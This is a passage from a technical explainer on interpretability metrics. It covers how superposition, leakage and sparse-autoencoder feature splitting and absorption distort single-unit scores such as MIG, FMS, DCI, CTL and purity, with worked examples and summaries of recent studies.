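| 512 | 100 | 56% | 56% | 0.01 | 87% |
| 4,096 | 10 | 73% | 71% | 0.03 | over 99.9% |
| 4,096 | 100 | 58% | 57% | 0.01 | 99.9% |

In this model, a wider network represents the concept more reliably, but the best neuron's score barely improves. With 100 active features, making the network eight times wider raises the linear readout's score from 87 to 99.9 per cent, but the best neuron's only from 56 to 58 per cent.

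The readout is so much better because it adds up many weak signals. Its squared ratio is the sum of all the neurons' squared ratios. For *d* = 512 and *K* = 10, a probe needs about the nine best neurons to reach 90 per cent accuracy and nearly 50 to reach 99 per cent. A plot of accuracy against the number of neurons would show this, but the gap between the top two neurons does not.

The low scores come mostly from misalignment between the target's direction and the neuron axes, and less from the overlap between features. Suppose we rotate all the feature directions together until the target lies exactly along one neuron's axis. The angles between features stay the same, but that neuron is now as accurate as the linear readout, and no other neuron responds to the target. MIG and FMS are both close to 1, even though the layer still represents far more features than it has neurons.

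Assuming that features point in random directions is extreme, because the neuron axes are often a privileged basis. How often features align with neurons in trained networks is an empirical question.

### What a low score leaves open

*GDLAM (2026)*, a study of models for robot learning that uses MIG, describes a small gap as a sign that a factor's information is "smeared across multiple units". That is one possibility among several:

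| Cause of the low score | MIG | FMS@1 | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts rotated by 45° | 0 | 0.33 | 100% |
| Superposition with random directions (*d* = 512, *K* = 10) | 0.03 | 0.25 to 0.36 | over 99.9% |
| 51 noisy copies | 0 | 0.24 to 0.35 | over 99.9% |
| No unit carries the concept | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |

In the row on copies, 51 units each contain the target plus independent noise of the same size as the signal. Each unit alone is 69 per cent accurate, and averaging all 51 removes most of the noise. These units respond to no other concept, so they are perfectly modular, but they score almost the same as randomly superposed features.

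A linear probe can separate absence from the other three causes, but it cannot separate those three from one another, because in each of them a single concept's direction has sizeable components along several neurons. The three causes differ in what else those neurons carry. To tell them apart, a researcher has to score the same neurons against other concepts, check whether the leading neurons are copies, and estimate the angles between the directions of different concepts.

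A linear probe can fail on superposition with many active features, as well as on exclusive-or, so its failure to find a concept doesn't prove that the concept is absent. Shi and colleagues survey results on how wide a layer must be for a decoder to recover every combination of *k* active features. A single linear map needs a width that grows almost with the square of *k*. Methods that search for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activations need a width roughly proportional to *k*, up to a logarithmic factor, if the directions are suitably spread out. At widths between these two, the sparse methods can recover all the features but no single linear map can.

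These guarantees cover the worst combination of features, so they are stricter than the average accuracies in the table for random directions. Where a linear readout is 87 per cent accurate, a better decoder might still recover the features fully, depending on their number and directions.

Training the readout does not necessarily help either. Shi and colleagues consider features that vary independently and equally, with directions spread as evenly as possible. An optimised linear readout then has a smaller squared error than one that uses the feature directions themselves, by a factor equal to the number of features per neuron. But the optimised readout is only a scaled-down version of the original, so it estimates the feature's strength better without changing the decisions of a classifier whose threshold can be adjusted.

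### The DCI score

Eastwood and Williams's framework partly separates the possible causes because it reports three scores instead of one: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). It first trains a predictor for each concept on all the units together, then records how important each unit is to each prediction. For a linear probe, the importance can be the size of the unit's weight. These importances form a table with one row per unit and one column per concept.

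Dividing each row by its sum gives the shares of a unit's importance that go to the different concepts. Dividing each column by its sum gives the shares of a concept's importance that come from the different units. With *H* for entropy, the scores are

disentanglement of a unit = 1 − *H*(shares in its row) / log(number of concepts)

completeness of a concept = 1 − *H*(shares in its column) / log(number of units).

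The overall disentanglement and completeness scores are averages weighted by total importance. Disentanglement measures modularity in the sense used earlier. Informativeness is one minus the normalised prediction error, so it serves the same purpose as the linear probe in the worked cases.

The table applies the formulas to small networks like those above, using the absolute weights of a linear probe as importances. In the row on copies, the network has two identical units for French and one for dog, and the probe divides its weight equally between the copies. In the last row, each of the three features is active on a third of the inputs.

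| Arrangement | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per concept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French copied to a second unit | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three features at 120° | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1 |

DCI distinguishes copies from rotation, since copies lower only completeness, but it does not reliably distinguish rotation from superposition. For example, rotating two perpendicular features by about 18° also gives a disentanglement of 0.20.

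The result also depends on the predictor. A probe with a penalty on the number of weights may use only one copy of French, which would raise completeness to 1. *Who Guards the Guardians?* proves a similar dependence for a network in which one factor is the cube of another and each has its own perfect unit. A nonlinear predictor can use either unit for either factor, so disentanglement falls below 1. If the first factor is normally distributed, a linear predictor can assign each factor to its own unit, and disentanglement stays at 1.

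Both averages also give almost no weight to a concept that no unit carries, because all its importances are close to zero. The same paper proves that when the network represents some independent factors perfectly and omits the others, disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 in large samples, and only informativeness falls. A study that reports only disentanglement, as many do, could therefore miss the complete absence of a concept.

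### Tests on redundant and mixed codes

*Who Guards the Guardians?* also tested the metrics on artificial codes with more units than factors, as in sparse autoencoders. The researchers calculated the units directly from the factors instead of training a network, so they knew the right answer in advance. Most tests used five independent factors and 1,000 inputs, and the researchers then increased the number of units per factor.

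Besides DCI, they examined the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with a different unit and averages the correlations of the best pairing. They also ran two information-based metrics, MIG and InfoMEC.

| How the units encode the factors | Ideal result | What happened as units were added |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled copies of single factors | No change | MCC and DCI disentanglement stayed stable |
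| Several nonlinear units per factor, none shared | No change | MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, and the information-based metrics also fell; DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 |
| Every unit a linear mixture of all factors | A low score throughout | DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 |

In the second row, two units might hold a factor's sine and cosine, as in Ridgeway and Mozer's orientation example. Metrics that measure how well one unit captures each factor give lower scores as each unit's share of the factor shrinks, even though the code loses no information. The lower scores are correct for anyone who wants to attribute a factor to a single unit, but they are not evidence that the factors are mixed together, because no unit here depends on more than one factor.

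The last row is more worrying for superposition, since disentanglement nearly doubles between 1.5 and 10 units per factor even though the units remain mixtures. This is probably because a large set of random mixtures includes some that happen to lie close to a single factor, and the predictor concentrates its importance on those. Searching for the best neuron among random directions also benefits from such chance matches. With many units, a high disentanglement score may therefore reflect the predictor's choice of units more than the layer as a whole.

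In the tests, correlation between factors also lowered MIG. With five or more factors and one perfect unit for each, MIG was about 0.8 when the factors were independent and about 0.2 when their correlation was 0.99.

The researchers conclude that no single metric is reliable for codes with more units than factors. They recommend using several metrics, a baseline of random units, and a control with equal numbers of units and factors. The baseline matters because in one test, pure noise scored 0.83 on MCC with half as many units as inputs. The researchers tested only constructed codes and acknowledge that they have not systematically studied learned ones.

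### Matching the units of two networks

The same problem arises when researchers compare two networks. One common approach pairs each unit in one network with a unit in the other and averages the correlations of the best pairing. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, showed that this score can be low even when the networks have learned the same features, if they distribute those features differently over their neurons.

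Their calculation assumes uncorrelated features with equal variance. Suppose one network has a separate unit for every feature, and each unit in the other is an equal mixture of *n* features. Scaling a mixture to unit variance gives each feature a weight of 1/√*n*, which is also the mixture's correlation with the matching single-feature unit. The score is therefore 1/√*n*, or 0.58 for mixtures of three. Now suppose both networks mix features in pairs, but one uses (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on while the other uses (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. Matched units then share one of their two features and correlate at 0.5.

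The factor of 1/√*n* also applies to attribution, where the neuron is correlated with a concept's labels instead of a single-feature unit. A neuron that sums five independent concepts, each present in half of the inputs, has a correlation of 0.45 with each of them. At its best threshold, it detects each with 69 per cent accuracy.

Longon and colleagues then checked whether training produces different arrangements. They trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, changing only the random starting weights within each pair. They then compared how the neurons combined the features that both networks represented. Almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

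They also trained a sparse autoencoder with 64 latents on each network and matched the latents instead of the neurons. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, approaching 1 for those with 32. It fell for the networks with 8 neurons. The researchers suspect that those two networks represented largely different features, in which case a low score would be accurate.

Results for image networks trained twice from different starting weights were similar but less uniform. In a vision transformer, matching latents gave a higher score than matching neurons at both layers tested, and the gain was larger at the deeper layer. In ResNet50, matching latents gave a higher score at the deep layer but a lower one at the intermediate layer. The researchers suggest that the intermediate layer may have less superposition, so that the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefit.

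In linear regression, the first network's latents generally predicted the second network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting latents from latents worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, except in the small networks with 32 neurons. Latent-to-latent prediction should have worked at least as well if the autoencoders had recovered the true features exactly. The researchers attribute the decline to accumulated reconstruction errors and extra dimensions. They acknowledge that they could not inspect how the large networks arrange their features, so the gains in those networks could come from something other than undoing superposition.

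### Similarity measures that ignore the axes

Some similarity measures do not depend on the choice of axes. In representational similarity analysis, researchers calculate how similar a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlate these similarities with another network's similarities for the same pairs. Linear centred kernel alignment compares the same values with a different normalisation. Rotating a network's activations does not change these similarities, so both measures would give a perfect score when comparing the rotated French-and-dog network with the original.

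They do respond to superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved that, for uncorrelated features and many inputs, both measures depend only on the overlaps between feature directions within each network. If *G*ᵢⱼ is the overlap between features *i* and *j* in one network and *G*′ᵢⱼ the overlap in the other, then

score ≈ Σ *G*ᵢⱼ*G*′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *G*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *G*′ᵢⱼ²), with each sum over all *i* and *j*.

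If two networks each have *d* neurons and represent the same *N* features in independent random directions, this comes to about *d*/(*d* + *N*). With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, it is about 0.09, so the networks appear almost unrelated even though they represent exactly the same features.

The measures can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than more heavily compressed pairs with identical features. The formula gives the same kind of result. Two networks that each have 300 neurons and 1,000 features, and share 800 of those features, score about 0.18. That is twice the score of the two 100-neuron networks with identical features.

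The information is often still recoverable. When the researchers trained autoencoders with access to the true feature values, linear regression on the recovered features predicted the other network's activations almost perfectly, as long as the features were sparse enough for the number of neurons. Autoencoders trained only on activations recovered most of the lost similarity.

They also compared 630 pairs of layers from the pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP. In most cases, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. Two choices weaken this evidence for superposition. The researchers trained the two autoencoders jointly, which already rewarded latents for predicting the other model, and they gave the regression twice as many latents as neurons. All three researchers behind the study on matching units also worked on this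 one, so the two studies are not independent confirmations.

Both analyses also depend on networks arranging their features differently. Liu and colleagues note that some kinds of neuron, such as cells that respond to faces, recur across individuals and species. Networks that learn similar arrangements would lose less similarity than networks with random feature directions, and prominent features with dedicated neurons might lose none.

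## Leakage between concepts and units

The designers of a concept bottleneck model assign a unit to each concept before training, so nobody has to search for the unit. It may still carry information beyond its concept, which is called leakage. Leakage lowers some single-unit scores and leaves others unchanged, depending partly on how researchers estimate information.

### How extra information gets into a concept unit

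In joint training, a common way to train these models, the network minimises

*w* × (error on the concepts) + (error on the final label),

where the weight *w* sets how much the concepts count. A soft model passes each concept's predicted probability to the final layer. A logit model passes the unbounded number from which the probability is calculated. Both leave room for extra information that reduces the error on the final label. A hard model rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 first.

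The "orange feathers" unit described earlier outputs 0.95 for one species and 0.75 for another. If these are the only orange species among four equally common ones, and the unit outputs 0.05 for the other two, it supplies 1.5 of the two bits needed to identify the species. A unit that encoded only whether the feathers are orange would supply one bit. Like the accuracy, the AUROC is unaffected by the extra half bit, because every orange bird still scores above every other bird.

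If this were the model's only unit, the final layer could identify the right species for 75 per cent of birds. If an overseer replaced every output with the true value, 1 or 0, accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, because the final layer would then classify all orange birds as the first species. The rounded predictions were already correct, so the overseer would have changed only the leaked part.

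Parisini and colleagues found the same effect in trained models. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a final layer trained on the true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own final layer when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones. The table compares pairs of models on three synthetic datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
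|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, *w* = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.00 |
| TabularToy | Logit, *w* = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.30 |
| dSprites | Logit, *w* = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.00 |
| dSprites | Logit, *w* = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.14 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, *w* = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, *w* = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.67 |

Both 3dshapes models predict nearly every concept and label correctly, but one falls 67 percentage points short of the reference when it receives the true concepts.

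### Subtracting what the true labels share

Since only information beyond what a flawless unit would carry counts as leakage, Parisini and colleagues subtract the amount that the true concept carries. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(unit *i*; label) − *I*(concept *i*; label)] / *H*(label)).

In the example with four species this is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for a pair of concepts:

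ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(unit *i*; unit *j*) / √(*H*(unit *i*) *H*(unit *j*)) − *I*(concept *i*; concept *j*) / √(*H*(concept *i*) *H*(concept *j*))).

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a model's score is the average over its concepts or pairs. A negative difference counts as zero because it indicates a badly learned concept. Mutual information is symmetric, so ICL can show that two units share too much information but not which one leaks.

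The subtraction in CTL can also hide leakage. Suppose the "orange feathers" unit has learned the wrong property and separates species 1 and 3 from species 2 and 4. It carries one bit about the species, just as the true concept does, so CTL is 0. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead measures *I*(label; units | true concepts), the information the units add about the label once the true concepts are known, which is one bit in this example.

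One way to estimate leakage is to train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the units, then compare their errors. In tests on synthetic data with 30 levels of leakage, the estimates fell as the leakage did in nearly all settings. The estimates also depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

CTL also scores units one at a time, so its average can greatly understate the combined effect of many small leaks. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, test groups of units. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the final label, then start with the weakest and add one at a time. For each group, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true values and another to predict it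 from the model's predicted values. The weakest concepts should predict the label poorly, so if the model's versions do much better, they must contain information beyond those concepts. The score subtracts the first classifier's F1 from the second's for each group and averages the differences, counting negative ones as zero.

Two older measures look only for information about other concepts. For the oracle impurity score, researchers train a small neural network for each pair of concepts to predict the true value of concept *j* from unit *i*, and record its AUROC. They repeat this with the true value of concept *i* in place of the unit. With *k* concepts, the score is

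(2/*k*) × √(Σ (AUROC from the unit − AUROC from the true concept)²), summed over all pairs.

The niche impurity score measures whether a group of units that excludes concept *j*'s own unit can jointly predict *j*. It can therefore detect information that no single unit holds.

Parisini and colleagues criticise both the oracle and niche scores. The oracle score was well above zero for hard models, which they regard as free of leakage by construction, and it changed considerably when they recalculated it for the same model. The niche score was very high for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose. However, Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found some leakage in hard models too, though less than in soft ones, so a nonzero score for a hard model is not always an error.

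Parisini and colleagues also correlated the scores with the intervention score on eight datasets. The correlations were 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL and −0.06 to 0.82 for the oracle score. CTL had a higher correlation than the oracle score on all eight datasets. ICL had a slightly lower correlation than the oracle score on three, although they write that both of their scores outperform it on every dataset. The comparison may favour CTL, because the intervention score is itself based on label accuracy.

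They then used CTL and ICL to look for causes of leakage. Removing a large share of the concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear final layer for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising *w* reduced leakage, though never to zero, and the models often failed to learn the task when *w* was above about 10.

Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. In these models, by contrast, a higher *w* increased the information each vector carried about other concepts.

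### A small leak in a gap measure

The mutual information gap (MIG) and the local score in Härle and colleagues' Feature Monosemanticity Score both compare a concept's best unit with the runner-up. Leakage can turn a unit that should know nothing about the concept into a strong runner-up. Take two independent concepts, *A* and *B*, each present in half of the inputs, and two units:

unit 1 = *A*

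unit 2 = *B* + λ*A*.

Unit 1 detects *A* perfectly, with no leakage from *B*. Unit 2 detects *B* perfectly but leaks a little of *A*, so its four possible values are 0, λ, 1 and 1 + λ. However small λ is, the exact value of unit 2 determines *A*. Both units therefore carry the full bit of information about *A*, and the exact gap for *A* is 0.

Researchers usually estimate the gap with bins. With 20 equal bins, each is (1 + λ)/20 wide. At λ = 0.1 the width is 0.055, so 0 and 0.1 fall in different bins, as do 1 and 1.1. At λ = 0.01 the width is 0.0505, so 0 and 0.01 share a bin, as do 1 and 1.01. Unit 2 then appears to carry no information about *A*.

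| Score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for *A*, 20 bins | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap for *B*, 20 bins | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local score for *A* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Local score for *B* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ICL, 20 bins | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The gap for *A* switches from 1 to 0 at λ = 1/19, or about 0.053. With 10 bins it switches at 1/9, so λ = 0.1 would also score 1. With 200 bins it switches at 1/199, so λ = 0.01 would score 0. The number of bins decides whether *A* looks perfectly isolated or not isolated at all.

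The local score uses a threshold rather than bins. A threshold just above 0 on unit 2 classifies *A* correctly except when only *B* is present, which gives an accuracy of 75 per cent and a local score of 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5. The accuracy and score are the same for any λ between 0 and 1, even 0.000001.

Noise makes both scores more sensible. Suppose unit 2 also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the unit then carries only 0.16 bits about *A*, the exact gap is 0.84, and the local score is 0.81. At λ = 0.01, both scores are at least 0.98. The important quantity is therefore the size of the leak relative to the noise, which a fixed number of bins reflects only by coincidence.

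*A* gets the low score in every case, although *A*'s own unit is flawless and the leak is in *B*'s. The low score is useful to someone who wants to remove *A* from the network, because removing unit 1 would not be enough. To find out whether *B*'s unit is safe to edit, they would have to compare that unit's information about different concepts, as the companion measure MIG-sup does. MIG-sup gives unit 2 a score of 0 at λ = 0.1 with 20 bins.

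### Correlated labels

Correlated concepts also lower gap measures. When two concepts agreed in 90 per cent of inputs, flawless units had a MIG of only 0.47. ICL subtracts the 0.53 bits that such concepts share, so flawless units score 0.

Suppose the two concepts are "long beak" and "black wings". If the beak unit responded to black wings instead, it would still detect long beaks with 90 per cent accuracy, but it would share a full bit of information with the wing unit, and ICL would rise to 0.47. The more strongly the concepts are correlated, the smaller such a difference in scores can be. If long beaks and black wings always occurred together, you couldn't determine from any score calculated on these images which of them the unit detects.

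The bird dataset CUB comes close to this. Its usual concept labels are the same for every image of a species, even when a branch hides the relevant part of the bird. A network that recognises the species could therefore predict all the concepts without detecting any of them in the image. If a unit responds only to visible feathers, its low activation when they are hidden counts as an error under these labels.

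*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020 used CUB, whose labels include errors and missing values. All the leakage scores above treat such labels as correct.

Edited images can separate concepts that always occur together in a dataset. The SUB test replaces one attribute of a bird with another, producing combinations that no species in CUB has. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) applied the test to six kinds of model trained on CUB. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 per cent of images, which is below chance, and correctly marked the old one as absent in 50 to 61 per cent. The results suggest that the units rely heavily on the rest of the bird.

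### CBM-Bench and its purity score

SUB is one of several tests in CBM-Bench, which Alshami and colleagues created because most studies judge concept bottleneck models by accuracy alone. The benchmark measures leakage with CTL and adds a score for purity, meaning that each concept should match one unit and no other. Its first step is the variation of information between true concept *i* and unit *j*:

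VIᵢⱼ = *H*(concept *i* | unit *j*) + *H*(unit *j* | concept *i*).

VIᵢⱼ is 0 if the concept and the unit determine each other. The agreement is 1/(1 + VIᵢⱼ), and purity is the best agreement minus the second-best, averaged over concepts.

Unlike MIG, purity falls when a unit carries anything besides its concept, because the extra content increases the second term of VI. In the λ example with 20 bins, both concepts have a purity of 0.67 without leakage. At λ = 0.1, *A* falls to 0.50 and *B*, whose unit leaks, falls further, to 0.17.

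The maximum depends on how common the concepts are. For two independent concepts each present in half of the inputs, perfect units score 0.67, because even unrelated units have an agreement of ⅓. If each concept is present in one input in a hundred, perfect units score 0.14, because rare concepts have so little entropy that any two rarely active units have high agreement even if they are unrelated. Purity also doesn't account for overlap between the true labels, so two concepts that always occur together would have a purity of 0 however good their units were.

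Alshami and colleagues tested six models that learn from concept labels. Three pass on hard concept predictions: an autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts one after another, and two versions of a stochastic model, which learns how the predictions vary together. The other three are the standard soft model, a concept embedding model and the minimal model. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) introduced the minimal model to prevent leakage.

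Besides CUB, the benchmark uses two datasets whose concepts are object parts. PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and Pascal-Part has 89 concepts for 20 classes. Each cell below gives concept accuracy, then label accuracy.

| Model | Concept predictions | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Hard | 96%, 72% | 98%, 9% | 97%, 58% |
| Stochastic, amortised | Hard | 96%, 73% | 98%, 10% | 96%, 70% |
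| Stochastic, global | Hard | 96%, 73% | 98%, 10% | 96%, 52% |
| Standard | Soft | 95%, 70% | 99%, 71% | 96%, 80% |
| Concept embedding | Soft | 96%, 73% | 98%, 75% | 96%, 81% |
| Minimal | Soft | 72%, 74% | 98%, 72% | 77%, 83% |
| Ordinary network | None | –, 73% | –, 77% | –, 89% |

The PartImageNet column is the clearest evidence of leakage. A classifier given the true values of all 40 concepts reaches only about 12 per cent class accuracy. The standard soft model, which has one number per concept and predicts the concepts with 99 per cent accuracy, reaches 71 per cent. Most of the information it uses to predict the class must therefore lie in the exact values of those numbers.

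The hard models leaked almost nothing on any dataset, as measured by CTL, while the soft models leaked more, especially on the two datasets of parts. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the soft models' high concept accuracy limits their leakage, but the PartImageNet results make this doubtful. CTL may also understate how much 40 units leak together, because it averages over single units.

Hard models also had higher purity on all three datasets. Every model was less pure on the part datasets, which the researchers attribute to parts being harder to recover separately. The low maximum for rare or paired concepts probably also contributes. In Pascal-Part, for instance, "left horn" and "right horn" each appear in 35 of 2,358 training images.

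Increasing the weight on the concepts during training had modest effects. All models were purest at the highest of the four weights. Higher weights reduced the soft models' leakage on PartImageNet but hardly changed it on CUB.

Another test removes concepts in order of their importance to the prediction and averages the remaining accuracy. On CUB, this average was 0.07 to 0.09 for the hard models, 0.10 for the standard soft model and 0.47 for the concept embedding model, which therefore spreads its evidence over many concepts. The researchers conclude that hard models rely on fewer concepts. On Pascal-Part, however, one hard model had a higher average than the standard soft model (0.19 against 0.11), and on PartImageNet the hard models' accuracy was already low before any concepts were removed.

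CBM-Bench also checks whether a unit depends on the right part of the image. One method of tracing a unit's output back to pixels placed 26 to 40 per cent of the evidence in the annotated region on CUB, but only 6 to 7 per cent on Pascal-Part. Another method gave 53 to 68 per cent on CUB, so the absolute figures depend heavily on the method and mean little by themselves.

The researchers add up CTL, purity and this localisation score to get an "intervention risk", which was higher for soft models. They call it a heuristic, and it does not measure what happens when someone corrects a concept.

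Measuring leakage and purity requires labelled concepts. For five models that discover their own concepts, the benchmark instead tests whether the image regions that most activate a unit form visually distinct clusters. In a study with 45 participants, the resulting score correlated at 0.51 with human judgements of polysemanticity, compared with 0.18 for an older score based on verbal descriptions. The weaker correlation has the smaller *p*-value, so the two correlations were probably computed from different numbers of ratings.

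### Is leakage a fault?

Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models have no real bottleneck. Training requires each unit to predict its concept, but the loss does not stop it from encoding other information. A single unit could even encode the entire input and still predict its concept. They consider this a design flaw because changing a unit that encodes other information changes more than its concept.

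Their minimal model adds a penalty on *I*(unit; input | concept), the information about the input that remains in the unit once the concept is known. In practice, the model adds noise to each unit and penalises the unit's squared distance from a fixed value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This penalty would pull the 0.95 and 0.75 for the two orange species towards the same number.

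In CBM-Bench, the penalty did not stop the leakage. No model can far exceed 12 per cent on PartImageNet without information from outside the 40 concepts, but the minimal model reached 72 per cent, so its units still carried a great deal of other information. Alshami and colleagues gave the penalty a fairly low weight, and a higher one might have worked better.

That limit is the starting point for Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Real lists of concepts are rarely complete, and a model without leakage can only be as accurate as its list allows. The paper therefore proposes "benign leakage", in which the missing information sits apart from the part of the representation that an overseer edits. In a hybrid model, which has free units next to the concept units, this comes to two conditions:

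- Sufficiency: given the true concepts, the free units carry as much information about the label as the input does.
- Localisation: given all the other units, concept *i*'s unit carries as much information about the label as the true concept *i* does given the other concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both by adding a loss term that measures the label error when the true values replace all concept predictions. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a hybrid model with 500 free units reached 73 per cent label accuracy, compared with 48 per cent for a model without leakage. The two models' concept AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.937 and 0.939.

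For each species, the five largest weights in the hybrid model's final layer included an average of 4.3 of the five that the model without leakage relied on most. Two copies of the model without leakage, trained from different starting weights, shared an average of 4.5. When the hybrid model was trained without the additional loss, it shared only 2.0 with the model without leakage.

The paper describes localisation as a formal version of monosemanticity. Attribution depends heavily on which units hold the extra information. If 500 free units hold it, the unit for "orange feathers" can still be modular, as Almudévar and colleagues want. The standard soft model on PartImageNet, however, has no free units, so it must store the extra information in the concept units.

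In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues replied in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* with a proof that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. Correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

A simpler invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose the label equals the concept, the concept unit is wrong on a random 10 per cent of inputs, and a free unit is 1 exactly when the concept unit is wrong. A final layer that flips the concept unit's value whenever the free unit is 1 makes no mistakes, and both conditions hold exactly. If an overseer corrects the concept unit's errors, the final layer still flips those values, and accuracy falls to 90 per cent.

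Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that properties of the units alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, because a correction's effect also depends on the final layer. The experiments by Verghese and colleagues are the stronger challenge because they test the proposed loss. Verghese and colleagues point out that overseers usually correct a few concepts, whereas the loss covers only the case in which all concepts are correct.

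They trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly, but in 91 per cent of the orders the average error rose above its starting value at some point. Harm was more common when the concepts explained less of the label.

The increases were small, averaging 0.0054 at their worst point, compared with a rise of 0.0198 after full correction in models without the loss. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error. The penalty reduced the average increase at the worst point to 0.0004 and the share of orders with any harm to 51 per cent, while label accuracy stayed at 78 per cent.

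## Sparse autoencoder latents as the units

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, a sparse autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts. Its loss adds the error in reconstructing a layer's activations to a penalty on active latents, and neither term requires one latent per concept. An autoencoder can therefore separate features that shared neurons and still divide a concept among its latents in ways the neurons did not.

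### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate latents for commas and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. The narrow latents usually overlap little. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* explains that inputs in the overlap would activate several latents at once and so raise the sparsity penalty.

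In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. *Tree SAE* describes a latent for female names alongside a second latent for the name "Lily". Training tends to push the first latent towards "female name except for Lily", so it doesn't fire where the second one does.

To see what this does to the scores, suppose half of the words in a dataset are female names. Half of these names are Anna, 30 per cent are Mary and 20 per cent are Lily. The values below come from the formulas for the mutual information gap (MIG) and the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), not from an experiment.

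| Latents | Best latent's accuracy | Runner-up's accuracy | MIG | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all female names | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One for each name (splitting) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| One for all female names and one for Lily | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| The same two, but the first is silent on Lily (absorption) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A linear probe on all the latents is 100 per cent accurate in every row. After splitting, the best latent detects only Anna and misses half of the names. After absorption, the general latent still detects 80 per cent of the names, but all its errors are on Lily, so a monitoring program that relied on it would miss every Lily. The overall accuracy of 0.90 does not show this, so it helps to score a latent separately on each subgroup of the concept.

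*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". If Mary also got her own latent, the general latent would fire only on Anna, giving the scores in the second row.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Absorption can arise even if the network has no superposition. Suppose two neurons represent "female name" along a direction *g* and "Lily" along a perpendicular direction *s*, both of length one. Anna and Mary then produce the activations *g*, and Lily produces *g* + *s*. An autoencoder with two latents can rebuild all of these perfectly in two ways:

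- Without absorption, the first latent has direction *g* and the second has direction *s*. Lily activates both, each with a value of 1.
- With absorption, the first latent has direction *g* but is silent on Lily. The second has direction (*g* + *s*)/√2 and fires on Lily with a value of √2.

If the penalty counts active latents, it is 2 for Lily in the first case and 1 in the second. If it adds up their activations, it is 2 and about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so absorption has the lower loss. The encoder can also implement absorption easily. For activations *x*, the first latent only has to calculate ReLU(*g* · *x* − *s* · *x*), which is 1 for Anna and Mary and 0 for Lily.

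The network's own features are perpendicular here, while the autoencoder's two directions are 45° apart. The saving depends on Lily always being a female name. If *s* sometimes occurred without *g*, the second latent would wrongly add some of *g*. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and others proved in 2024 that absorption lowers the loss when the specific feature occurs only with the general one.

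The same saving can merge independent concepts. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a single "red triangle" latent that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle". It rebuilds the activations equally well with one active latent instead of two. A search for "red" may then find only latents for particular red shapes.

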